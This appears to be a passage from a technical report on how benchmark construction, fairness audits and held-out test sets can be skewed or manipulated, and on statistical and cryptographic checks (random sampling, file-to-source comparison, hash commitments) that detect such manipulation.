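A four-point gap would often be mistaken for a real difference. If errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.8 points, so four points is slightly above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone who deliberately replaced 50 questions could move the gap by up to ten points, so the careless test maker produced 40% of that maximum shift without looking at B's answers.

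Real models tend to share some of their errors, and this shrinks the gap. Write q for the chance that B is right on a question that A fails. Then

expected gap = (share of the test replaced) × q

If the two models have the same accuracy p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if the models always fail together), then q = p × (1 − ρ). For the example:

| Correlation between the models' errors | B's accuracy on the 50 new questions | A's total | B's total | Gap |
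|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
| 0.25 | 60% | 76% | 79% | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 76% | 78% | 2 points |
| 1 | 0% | 76% | 76% | none |

Correlated errors make the comparison between A and B fairer, but they make B's score less accurate. With a correlation of 1, both models score 76%, although each would answer 80% of the pool correctly. A third model that is equally accurate on the pool but fails on different questions would still score 80% and rank above both.

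Using several models as the filter spreads the penalty across those models. Suppose the maker adds 50 questions that at least one of A and B fails. If their errors are independent, each gets 44% of the new questions right and scores 78.2% overall, so neither gains an advantage over the other. But a third model, C, whose failures weren't used in the filter, still scores 80%. Models outside the filter gain an advantage over those inside it, and this advantage is larger when the two groups' errors overlap less.

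Choosing items for a good reason can still change how models rank. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and answers of existing benchmarks and changed only how much each question counted. Giving a question a weight of zero is the same as leaving it out. They wanted the ranking to match how helpful users would find the models, which they estimated with software trained on human preferences. They learned the weights from one set of models and applied them to others. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the original benchmarks put 54% of pairs in the same order as the target ranking, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the reweighted ones put 78% in that order. The models' answers stayed the same, so the weights alone changed the order. The new ranking is not necessarily the right one, since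 the target was itself a software estimate of people's preferences.

### Can a set of failures serve as a benchmark?

If the maker in the example had replaced all 1,000 questions instead of 50, A would score zero and B would still score 80%. Bowman's talk slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, start with this kind of dataset, made up entirely of examples that a particular system fails. The target system scores zero by design and similar systems score low, so the ranking partly reflects how closely each model resembles the target, a pattern Bowman calls a ranking artifact.

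The argument also applies to absolute scores. Anyone who collects enough of a system's errors or debatable judgments can build a test on which it scores zero. People make errors too, so the same method could produce a language test on which humans score 0%. Bowman argues that such a method doesn't measure how good anyone is at the task. Low scores on these tests also encourage people to underestimate the technology, which Bowman worries will delay work on the risks of systems that work well.

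Bowman also objects that difficulty is a poor substitute for coverage. A benchmark should represent a task, but if items are chosen because a model fails them, the benchmark's content depends on that model's quirks. The proposed alternative is to decide which skills and subjects matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample of items, and check each one thoroughly. This is slow, but the resulting test can be small.

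The reply is that a representative test can miss important failures. If a model is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions, 1,000 random ones will turn up only about ten failures, perhaps too few to show a pattern. A set of collected failures can show that a model can't count objects or follow a sequence of colours, while a random sample would have to be very large to show the same thing. Bowman accepts much of this and recommends collecting failures to train models, analyse their behaviour and decide what a proper test should cover.

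So the disagreement is mostly about what readers can conclude from the score. One genuine failure on an easy question proves that the weakness exists, however the question was found, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is. Scores on a set of such questions can't support a ranking of models unless every model had a similar chance of contributing failures to the set.

Bowman's zero also depends on the model giving the same answer every time, which current language models often don't do. A model may fail a question on one attempt and pass it on the next. Some of the collected failures will then be due to chance, so the model will score well above zero when it is tested on them again.

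### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind relied on such occasional failures when it built a benchmark of easy questions, which it released in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple ones. A typical question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

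Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and, in May and June 2026, put each one four times to each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, which they say was meant to remove tasks that models had already mastered. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. 321 questions met the criteria. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of four closely related prompts built from one of these questions.

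This filter is much gentler than the one Bowman describes. If all five models get a question right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 answers is wrong is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

so the filter lets through many questions that no model finds especially hard. The scores are consistent with this. The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right every time on repeated attempts at all four prompts in a family.

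The stricter measure gives each prompt more influence. One prompt is 0.18% of the exam, but a model that fails it fails the whole family, which is 0.74%. One wrong answer in the key could therefore lower a model's score by 0.74 percentage points. Such errors are probably rarer here than in Humanity's Last Exam, because a reviewer can count mugs more reliably than check a physics derivation.

The 85.8% covers only tasks on which at least one recent model had already made an error, so it isn't the share of all simple tasks on which the best models are reliable. If the filter had discarded nine candidate questions for every one it kept, the top models' reliability on all the candidates would probably be much higher than 85.8%. The five older models on the panel made no errors on the discarded questions, so the newer ones would probably make few.

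The filter may also have affected the ranking. The panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so Google and Anthropic each had twice as many chances as OpenAI for a model's failure to put a question on the exam. New models often resemble their predecessors from the same company, and if they inherit some of their weaknesses, the exam would be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's current models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models do hold the top two places. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

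That order is weak evidence of bias, because OpenAI's models may be the most reliable. The small Flash-Lite model probably failed more questions than the rest of the panel, and its failures may be a poor guide to the weak spots of much larger models. Google could test for this bias by using its filter records to remove each question family whose original question only one company's models had failed, then ranking the 18 models again. If the order stayed the same, the makeup of the panel would be unlikely to explain it.

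The next edition may be harder to check in this way. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is running a public contest until December 15 for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, and expects the winning entries to help shape future versions. Entrants choose which models to try their ideas on. If most of them use the same popular chatbot, its failures will be overrepresented among the entries, and that chatbot will be at a disadvantage on the next exam unless Google tests every entry on a balanced panel of models before choosing.

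## When can the score in a fairness audit be trusted?

A company undergoing a fairness audit usually holds the only records of its model's decisions, and it wants to pass. An auditor can therefore calculate a selection-rate ratio correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The score can be trusted if someone other than the company drew the sample at random from complete records, and if the smallest group is large enough that replacing two or three people in it wouldn't change the verdict.

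### From a sample of decisions to a verdict

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical audit. The audited company holds the model and all its data but discloses only part of the data. An outside auditor computes the required fairness measure on that part and compares it with a threshold, often a ratio of 0.8. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, may later examine the full data to check whether the disclosed part was representative.

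The employer in the earlier example selected 60% of 940 majority applicants and 45% of 60 minority applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. Suppose those 1,000 people are a sample from a year's 20,000 applicants (18,800 majority and 1,200 minority), and the selection rates are the same in the full records. Replacing two people in the sample lifts the ratio above 0.8. Reaching 0.8 in the full records would take 36 replacements, because the number of minority applicants selected would have to rise from 540 to 576. Changing the verdict therefore takes 18 times as many replacements in the full records as in the sample.

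### The four-fifths rule and small numbers

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

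The agencies explained the rule a year later in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). They call it a rule of thumb for directing enforcement at serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. In one of their examples, an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. The employer must then show that its selection method is related to the job or justify it another way. Employers with a ratio below 0.8 face more questions, but a higher ratio doesn't prove that they didn't discriminate.

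In one of the two examples with small numbers, an employer hires three of 20 male applicants and one of 10 female applicants. The women's rate is 10% and the men's is 15%, a ratio of 0.67. The agencies say that four hires are too few to show adverse impact, and hiring one more woman and one fewer man would in fact reverse the result. The women's rate would then be 20% and the men's 10%, and the men would be below the threshold.

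The guidance illustrates this with a larger example. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the white rate. If one more Black applicant had been hired in place of a white one, the rates would be 20% for Black applicants and just under 19% for white applicants. The agencies consider enforcement generally inappropriate when "the selection of one, different person for one job" would reverse which group does better. In effect, they were using a flip count in 1979, with hires instead of test items.

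The guidance's exception applies only when changing a few selections would give the minority the higher rate. For the employer with 1,000 applicants, that would take nine changes, so the exception would not apply. Yet giving just two majority applicants' places to minority applicants would lift the ratio above 0.8 and change the verdict.

The agencies chose not to rely mainly on significance tests because, when an employer hires few people, these tests often miss even a large, real difference between groups. If the employer with 80 white and 20 Black applicants had the same numbers every year, it would take about 15 years of hiring data for the standard test to reach the usual 5% level. The guidance says a lower rate that persists over time can count as adverse impact, so an auditor with a small sample should ask for data from earlier years.

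The ratio of selection rates can also miss a disparity when nearly everyone passes. The agencies give the example of a rule against arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would count this difference as adverse impact because it is based on nationwide figures.

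The score also depends on who counts as an applicant. The guidance excludes anyone who withdraws, even informally, from the calculation. The employer with 1,000 applicants could pass at 0.804 if its files listed four rejected minority applicants as withdrawn. Under the guidance, employers should also keep records of everyone who was an applicant at any stage, which an auditor can use to check the withdrawals.

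Federal agencies are moving away from the rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the commission's reading of disparate impact law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The federal personnel office (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes that proposal as under White House review.

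Rescission would leave Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in place. Ogletree notes that the statute still allows disparate-impact claims, which private plaintiffs can bring, and that some states and cities are adding their own requirements. Auditors and researchers can keep using 0.8, but they should describe it as a convention.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on July 5, 2023.

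The main number is the selection-rate ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The 1979 federal guidance did not require combinations. They can reveal a disadvantage that doesn't show in the separate figures, but the groups are smaller. The city sets no pass mark, so readers who apply 0.8 to a published summary are taking that threshold from the federal rule.

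Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor compares groups' scoring rates, which the city's rule defines as the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. About half of all applicants score above the median, so the rates are seldom tiny and their ratio doesn't make the large jumps that occur when favourable decisions are rare. But an employer with few jobs may interview only the top 5%. Two groups can have equal shares above the median and very unequal shares in the top 5%, and the required ratio would not show that difference.

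The rules give preference to historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. The National Law Review reports that an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' records if the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling records makes the groups larger and the ratios steadier, but it can hide one employer's results. If a company supplies 100 of 10,000 pooled records, its applicants make up 1% of the data, so its treatment of them hardly affects the ratio it publishes.

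An employer with too little historical data for a statistically significant audit may use test data instead. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that the published summary must then explain why test data were used and how they were generated and obtained. This explanation matters because whoever writes the test data can choose the audit's results.

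DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows an auditor to leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. But the reliability of a category's selection rate depends on how many people are in the category, not on their share of the data. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could omit a category of 1,999, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be at most 1.1 percentage points. In an audit of 200 people, a category of five would need a ratio, even though the standard error could be 22 points.

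One person can also change whether a category needs a ratio. In an audit of 1,000 people, a category needs one if it has at least 20 people. According to Ogletree, the rules require the summary to justify leaving out a ratio and to give the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. This limits the harm, because a reader can divide that rate by the highest group's rate to get the missing ratio.

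The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their category was unknown, so that a reader can compare that number with the flip count. For the employer with 1,000 applicants, removing four rejected minority applicants was enough to reach 0.8. Missing categories could easily explain such a pass if the summary listed 300 people as unknown, but not if it listed three.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that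 the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the department had found one.

The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An agency that struggles with missing audits is unlikely to find skewed ones, because an audit based on a hand-picked sample looks like any other, while anyone can see when a company has posted no audit.

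### Testing data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data but does not prescribe a ratio. For high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on.

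These duties apply directly to a company that tests its model on a convenient selection of files. But Article 10 sets no minimum group size and no test for "sufficiently representative", so an auditor has to choose both. Article 74 lets national authorities demand full access to the testing data where their work requires it. If they also obtain the records behind those data, they can check how the company made the selection.

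Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to hiring tools from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so companies should check the current text for the deadline rather than rely on older guides.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

An auditor needs a complete list of decisions to draw a random sample. The list should include every decision in a stated period, with applicants marked if they withdrew or their group is unknown. Its length should match a figure that the company did not prepare for the audit, such as a job board's count of applications. The company should finalize the list before it learns which records the auditor wants. If a cryptographic hash of the file is published, the auditor can later confirm that nobody changed it.

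Random sampling prevents the company from influencing the sample, but the score can still be wrong by chance. If an auditor draws 1,000 of the employer's 20,000 applicants at random, about 60 will be from the minority. The model should fail because its true ratio is 0.75, but roughly a third of such samples would show 0.8 or more, and the model would pass.

Much of this error comes from sampling too few people from the small group, and the auditor can reduce it without reading more files. If the auditor draws 500 people at random from each group, the total is still 1,000 files, but the chance of a wrong pass falls to about one in nine. The uneven sampling doesn't distort the ratio, because the auditor calculates each group's rate separately. If the decisions are already in a database, the auditor may not need to sample, because computing the ratio on all 20,000 records takes no more effort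 and removes the sampling error.

An auditor who does sample should report an interval for each group's rate. With 60 minority and 940 majority applicants, the 95% intervals are

minority: 45% ± 12.6 points, or 32% to 58%

majority: 60% ± 3.1 points, or 57% to 63%

With 500 people from each group, the minority's interval narrows to 41% to 49%, or is slightly narrower still because 500 is a large part of the 1,200. The majority's interval widens a little, to 56% to 64%. Separate intervals show which group is causing the uncertainty, but an interval for the ratio alone would not.

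For the original sample, the ratio's own 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with a serious disparity and with almost none. The auditor should call that result inconclusive. If the rules insist on a yes or a no, somebody has to decide who bears the doubt:

- If the company must prove compliance, the whole interval has to lie above 0.8. A model that selected 60% of both groups in the sample would only just pass, because the lower end would be 0.81.
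- If the auditor must prove a violation, the whole interval has to lie below 0.8. The model would fail only if it selected 20 or fewer of the 60 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.56 or less.

Statistics can't settle which of these is fairer. Including more minority applicants in the audit reduces both problems, and is a better use of its budget than debating the burden of proof with a sample of 60.

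### Testing a sample that the company chose

Sometimes the auditor has to accept the company's sample, for instance because the law restricts who may see the full data. A supervisory authority with access to everything can then test whether the sample is representative. Lafargue and colleagues set out a method that works as follows:

1. Choose a distance, a number that measures how much a sample differs from the full data.
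2. Draw many random samples of the same size as the company's and measure the distance of each one.
3. Find the distance that 95% of the random samples stay within.
4. Measure the company's sample. If it lies farther away than that, reject the claim that it is an ordinary random draw.

A simple way to measure how far a sample is from the full data is to take the gap between the minority's selection rates in the two. In 95% of random samples of 1,000 from the employer's records, this gap would be no more than about 12 points. Suppose the company submitted a sample in which the model selected 29 of 60 minority applicants. The selection rate would be 48.3% and the gap 3.3 points, so the sample would pass both the representativeness test and the audit, with an audit score of 0.806.

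Lafargue and colleagues found that tests of this kind can fail to detect a skewed sample. Skew is easier to detect in larger samples, because random draws then stay closer to the full data. With 10,000 of the 20,000 records, the sample would include about 600 minority applicants, and 95% of random draws would fall within about 3 points of the full-data rate, so the same rate of 48.3% would now fail the test.

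The choice of distance also affects what a test can detect. A distance that uses only group and decision can't detect, for example, that a sample has unusually few older applicants. More general distances compare many details at once, but a small change in one detail can be hidden by ordinary variation in the others. An authority could run several tests and reject a sample that fails any of them, but honest companies would then fail more often. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would reject about 19% of honest random samples. The authority can correct for this by running all the tests on its own random draws and adjusting the cutoffs until only 5% of the draws fail any test.

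An authority with the full data can compute the ratio on all the records, so it doesn't need the test to learn whether the model is fair. The test is more useful for deciding whether the company misled the auditor. When the sample is small, passing the test is only weak evidence of honesty. A company could also fail without intending to mislead, for example if it exported its most recent files for convenience.

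The test also takes the full records as true. If somebody edited them before the authority arrived, the company's sample may match them perfectly.

### Comparing files with their sources

An auditor can look for edited or invented records by taking files at random and comparing each with its source, such as the original application and the message that told the applicant the result. Suppose a test set has N items, k of them are substitutions that a comparison would expose, and the auditor checks m items. The chance of missing every substitution is

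C(N − k, m) / C(N, m) ≈ (1 − m/N)ᵏ

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. With 10 substitutions among 1,000 items and 100 checks, this is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the auditor has a 65% chance of meeting at least one.

| Substitutions among 1,000 items | Chance that 100 random checks meet at least one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 777 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
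| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | over 99% | 57 |

Checking 100 files works well for finding large-scale tampering but poorly for finding the few substitutions that can reverse a fairness verdict, which in the employer's case took only two. Even if all 100 files are in order, the auditor can't rule out a couple of dozen substitutions, because a check of this size would miss all 28 out of 28 about one time in 20.

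These figures assume that the auditor recognises every substitution they check. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance of catching at least one of the 10 falls from 65% to about 40%. Reading 100 files carefully may therefore be more useful than skimming 200.

The auditor can do much better than random checking by working out which files the verdict depends on. Raising the employer's ratio with the fewest substitutions requires adding selected minority applicants to the data. After the two substitutions there are 29 such applicants, so checking all 29 would certainly find both substitutions, whereas random checks would need 777 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor should still check some files at random, because a company that knew the plan could make its changes elsewhere. Changing the ratio through majority applicants takes at least 36 replacements,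 and 100 random checks would almost certainly include one of them.

Comparing files with their sources can't reveal a missing file. If the company left out four rejected minority applicants, every remaining file would still match its source. The auditor also has to start from the original applications and check that they are in the test set. The employer rejected 33 minority applicants, and checking 17 of their applications at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of the four missing applicants.

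Substitutes who are real people are harder to catch. If the company replaced two rejected applicants with two selected ones from a different year, the new files would match their sources except for the date, so an auditor who checked only names, groups and decisions would pass them. The auditor could discover that two people were missing by checking the files against a list of the original year's applications, provided the list came from somewhere the company could not edit, such as the job board.

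## What do held-out test sets protect against, and what do they leave open?

Model developers can't see the items in a held-out test set until scoring, and sometimes not even afterwards. This stops developers from training on the items and outsiders from writing replacements or rewordings tailored to them. The organisation that holds the items can still change them, and it needs only a few replacements to reverse a close ranking. Its changes are harder to notice because nobody outside has the original test to compare with. Secrecy also hides honest mistakes from people who might have spotted them.

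### Training on the test

Anyone who has the test items can get a high score without being good at the task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. Its makers released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves people had made. They never report public-game scores on their official leaderboard.

Developers can also train on public items by accident, because they collect training text from the web. *BetterBench* (2024) recommends putting a unique identifier (a canary string) in every test file so that developers can filter the files out. Another option is to encrypt the files and publish the key, which defeats most automatic collection. Both measures depend on developers wanting to avoid the items, while keeping the items off the web also protects against developers who would willingly train on them.

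Keeping test items secret protects less when they closely resemble public ones. A developer can have a model write thousands of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened to the two earlier versions of the benchmark, whether deliberately or by accident. Those versions represent coloured grids as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had evidently learned from ARC data, but it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles. For the third version, the makers designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones.

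Even when test items are hidden, a public format may help developers raise scores. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5, developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, far outscored Fable 5 on that benchmark. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the two models were statistically tied. Targeted training on similar puzzles is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and the result doesn't show that the company trained Opus 5 on the hidden games.

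### Who can see the hidden items

Three well-known benchmarks hold items back in different ways. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI. The research group Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI partly owns. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published most of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and kept a private set to check for overfitting, which here means doing well on the published questions without a matching gain in ability.

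| Benchmark | Public items | Hidden items | Who can see the hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | 25 | 55 | ARC Prize, and model providers' servers during tests |
| ARC-AGI-3, fully private set | the same 25 | 55 | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners |
| FrontierMath, version 2 | 12 | 326 | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for part of the set |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | a private set | the organisers |

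ARC Prize has to send the games to a company's servers to test its commercial model, so it calls the first set semi-private. It requires companies to agree to keep no data, but acknowledges that some items may leak over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the previous version, with 120 tasks in each hidden set.

A leak of just one of the 55 games could raise a model's total score by up to 1.8 points. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, so perfect play on one leaked game would have more than quadrupled its score. Models score higher now, but 1.8 points could still reverse a close ranking.

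ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect leaks. If models do better on the public items because they have seen them, a shrinking gap may mean that the hidden items have leaked too. This check requires knowing which set is harder to begin with, but the foundation's documents contradict each other on this. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. In its testing policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private set and accepts a difference of up to 15 points as normal. The foundation may have changed its mind after more testing, but outsiders can't check because they can't play the hidden games.

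Scale AI, one of the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, says it periodically uses the exam's private questions to measure overfitting to the public ones. The main score still comes from the public questions, which anyone can inspect but any developer can also train on.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and competes on its leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and can see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout of 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else, so an outside inspection would need the consent of one of the companies being tested.

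Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them this, and Epoch accepts that it should have. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. It added that labs benefit from a test their models haven't seen.

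This dispute has produced no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can gain from seeing the test without training on it, for instance by picking the version of its model that scores best on those problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) listed Anthropic's Fable 5 first on the corrected FrontierMath that Epoch released in June 2026, so OpenAI's access had not guaranteed it the lead. That is weak evidence about whether the access helped, because Fable 5 may simply have been better at mathematics.

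The holdout gives a more direct test. If OpenAI's models did much better on the other 250 problems than on the 50 held-out problems, and rival models didn't, that would suggest seeing the solutions had helped. But with scores near 50%, one model's results on the two sets could differ by up to about 15 points by chance. OpenAI also has the statements of those 50 problems and could hire mathematicians to solve them.

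Hidden errors were a larger problem than any known misuse. In May 2026, a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version fixed 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350.

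Outsiders found faults in Humanity's Last Exam sooner than in FrontierMath because they could read the questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an independent revision of the exam, cites a critique that the research group FutureHouse published in July 2025, six months after the exam came out. The organisers had run a bug bounty until March 2025, and under Scale AI's terms anyone who posted an error publicly lost the chance of a reward. People who weren't seeking a reward could still publish errors. Secrecy probably explains only part of the delay in finding FrontierMath's faults, since checking one of its problems can take a specialist hours or days.

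### Proving that the items stayed the same

The holder of a test can prove, without showing anyone the items, that they haven't changed. It puts the test file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Even a tiny edit to the file gives a very different string. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same SHA-256 string.

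The procedure takes four steps:

1. Before scoring, the holder publishes the hash of the complete test file, including the answers.
2. It scores the models.
3. When it retires the test, it releases the file.
4. Anyone can hash the released file and compare the result with the published hash.

A matching hash proves that this exact file existed before scoring, but not that its items were sound or fairly chosen, because the test's holder can hash a file full of substituted items too. The holder could also publish hashes of several files and later reveal whichever one it preferred, so it should commit to one file in one public place.

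A matching hash also doesn't prove that the holder scored the models on that file. *TRUCE* (2024) closes this gap by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the scoring used the committed file. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Alternatively, secure hardware can receive the file, check it against the commitment and run the test itself. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes similar proofs of other facts about a hidden dataset. An auditor could use one to confirm that a test has at least 200 people in each group. These methods still require a published hash, and they take far more resources than publishing the hash alone.

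Outsiders can look for faulty items if the holder commits to each item separately. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) explains that under TRUCE, an auditor picks item numbers at random and the holder reveals only those items. Ten problems would have been enough to show that FrontierMath contained faulty ones, since 42% of its problems were faulty and the chance of drawing ten sound ones was under 1%. Deliberate substitutions are harder to find. If four items in a 500-item test were replaced, a random sample of ten would have only an 8% chance of including any of them.

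Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, suggests publishing the questions and hashing only the answers, so that models can be tested on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism without giving out the correct answers. The published hashes also stop the holder from quietly changing the answer key. But a hash can't protect an answer that is easy to guess (four tries would reveal the answer to a four-option question). Hashing also makes errors in the key harder to find, because a correct response to a question with a wrong key shows up only as a mismatch.

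### Change logs, item records and second copies

Honest maintainers also have to change tests, so they should number each version and log what changed. Epoch's change log gives the number of problems corrected and removed in each part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* keeps the earlier results online under dated names. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Someone who chose changes on that scale to manipulate the ranking could produce almost any order. Epoch reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, an account reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A log includes only the changes that the maintainer discloses. Publishing a hash of each version would let readers check for undisclosed changes once the items are public.

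A record of each item's origin can reveal skewed selection. It should show who wrote the item, when, which models the writer tried it on and who reviewed it. An outsider could then see whether most items entered the test because one company's model failed them. But the holder writes the records and could falsify them. Contributors provide an independent check if they keep copies of what they submitted.

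If a second organisation has a copy of the test, it can rerun the scoring and notice an altered item before the test is retired. OpenAI could do this for much of FrontierMath, but it has a stake in the results. An independent academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods and policy, but not every test result. Items can also leak from each extra copy, so the second holder needs good security as well as independence.

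Releasing retired items lets the public check everything else: the hash, the answers, the change log and the contributors' copies. ARC Prize publishes a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, and each new version would be a natural time to release the old hidden tasks, although its policy doesn't commit it to doing so. Developers can then train on the released items and on imitations of them, so the next test has to be different.

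### Drawing items from a larger pool

The holder can give up control over which items models face by drawing them at random from a larger pool. An auditor can draw a company's files in the same way. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes a method that lets outsiders check the draw. The holder first publishes a statement S that fixes the numbered pool, such as its hash. Later, a public source such as NIST's randomness beacon, which broadcasts random numbers, publishes a new number R. The seed that selects the items is

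seed = Hash(S followed by R)

The holder can't predict R when it fixes the pool, and any change to S would produce a different draw. Election auditors choose ballots to recount in a similar way, sometimes using dice instead of the beacon.

If a test draws 500 items at random from a pool of 5,000, and someone plants four substitutions in the pool, each has a one-in-ten chance of being in the test. The chance that all four are is about one in 10,000. To get four into the test on average, they would need to plant 40, which is ten times as many but still 0.8% of the pool, the same share as four items in a fixed test of 500. A random draw therefore helps most when each extra substitution is difficult or risky, and helps little if the pool's holder can fill it freely.

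### Repeated submissions and the Ladder

Published scores reveal something about hidden answers even when the answers stay secret. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, participants submit predictions and see their score on part of the hidden answer key. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
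2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random lists would produce a final score of about 57%. On any other items, the same method would be right only half the time. The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers.

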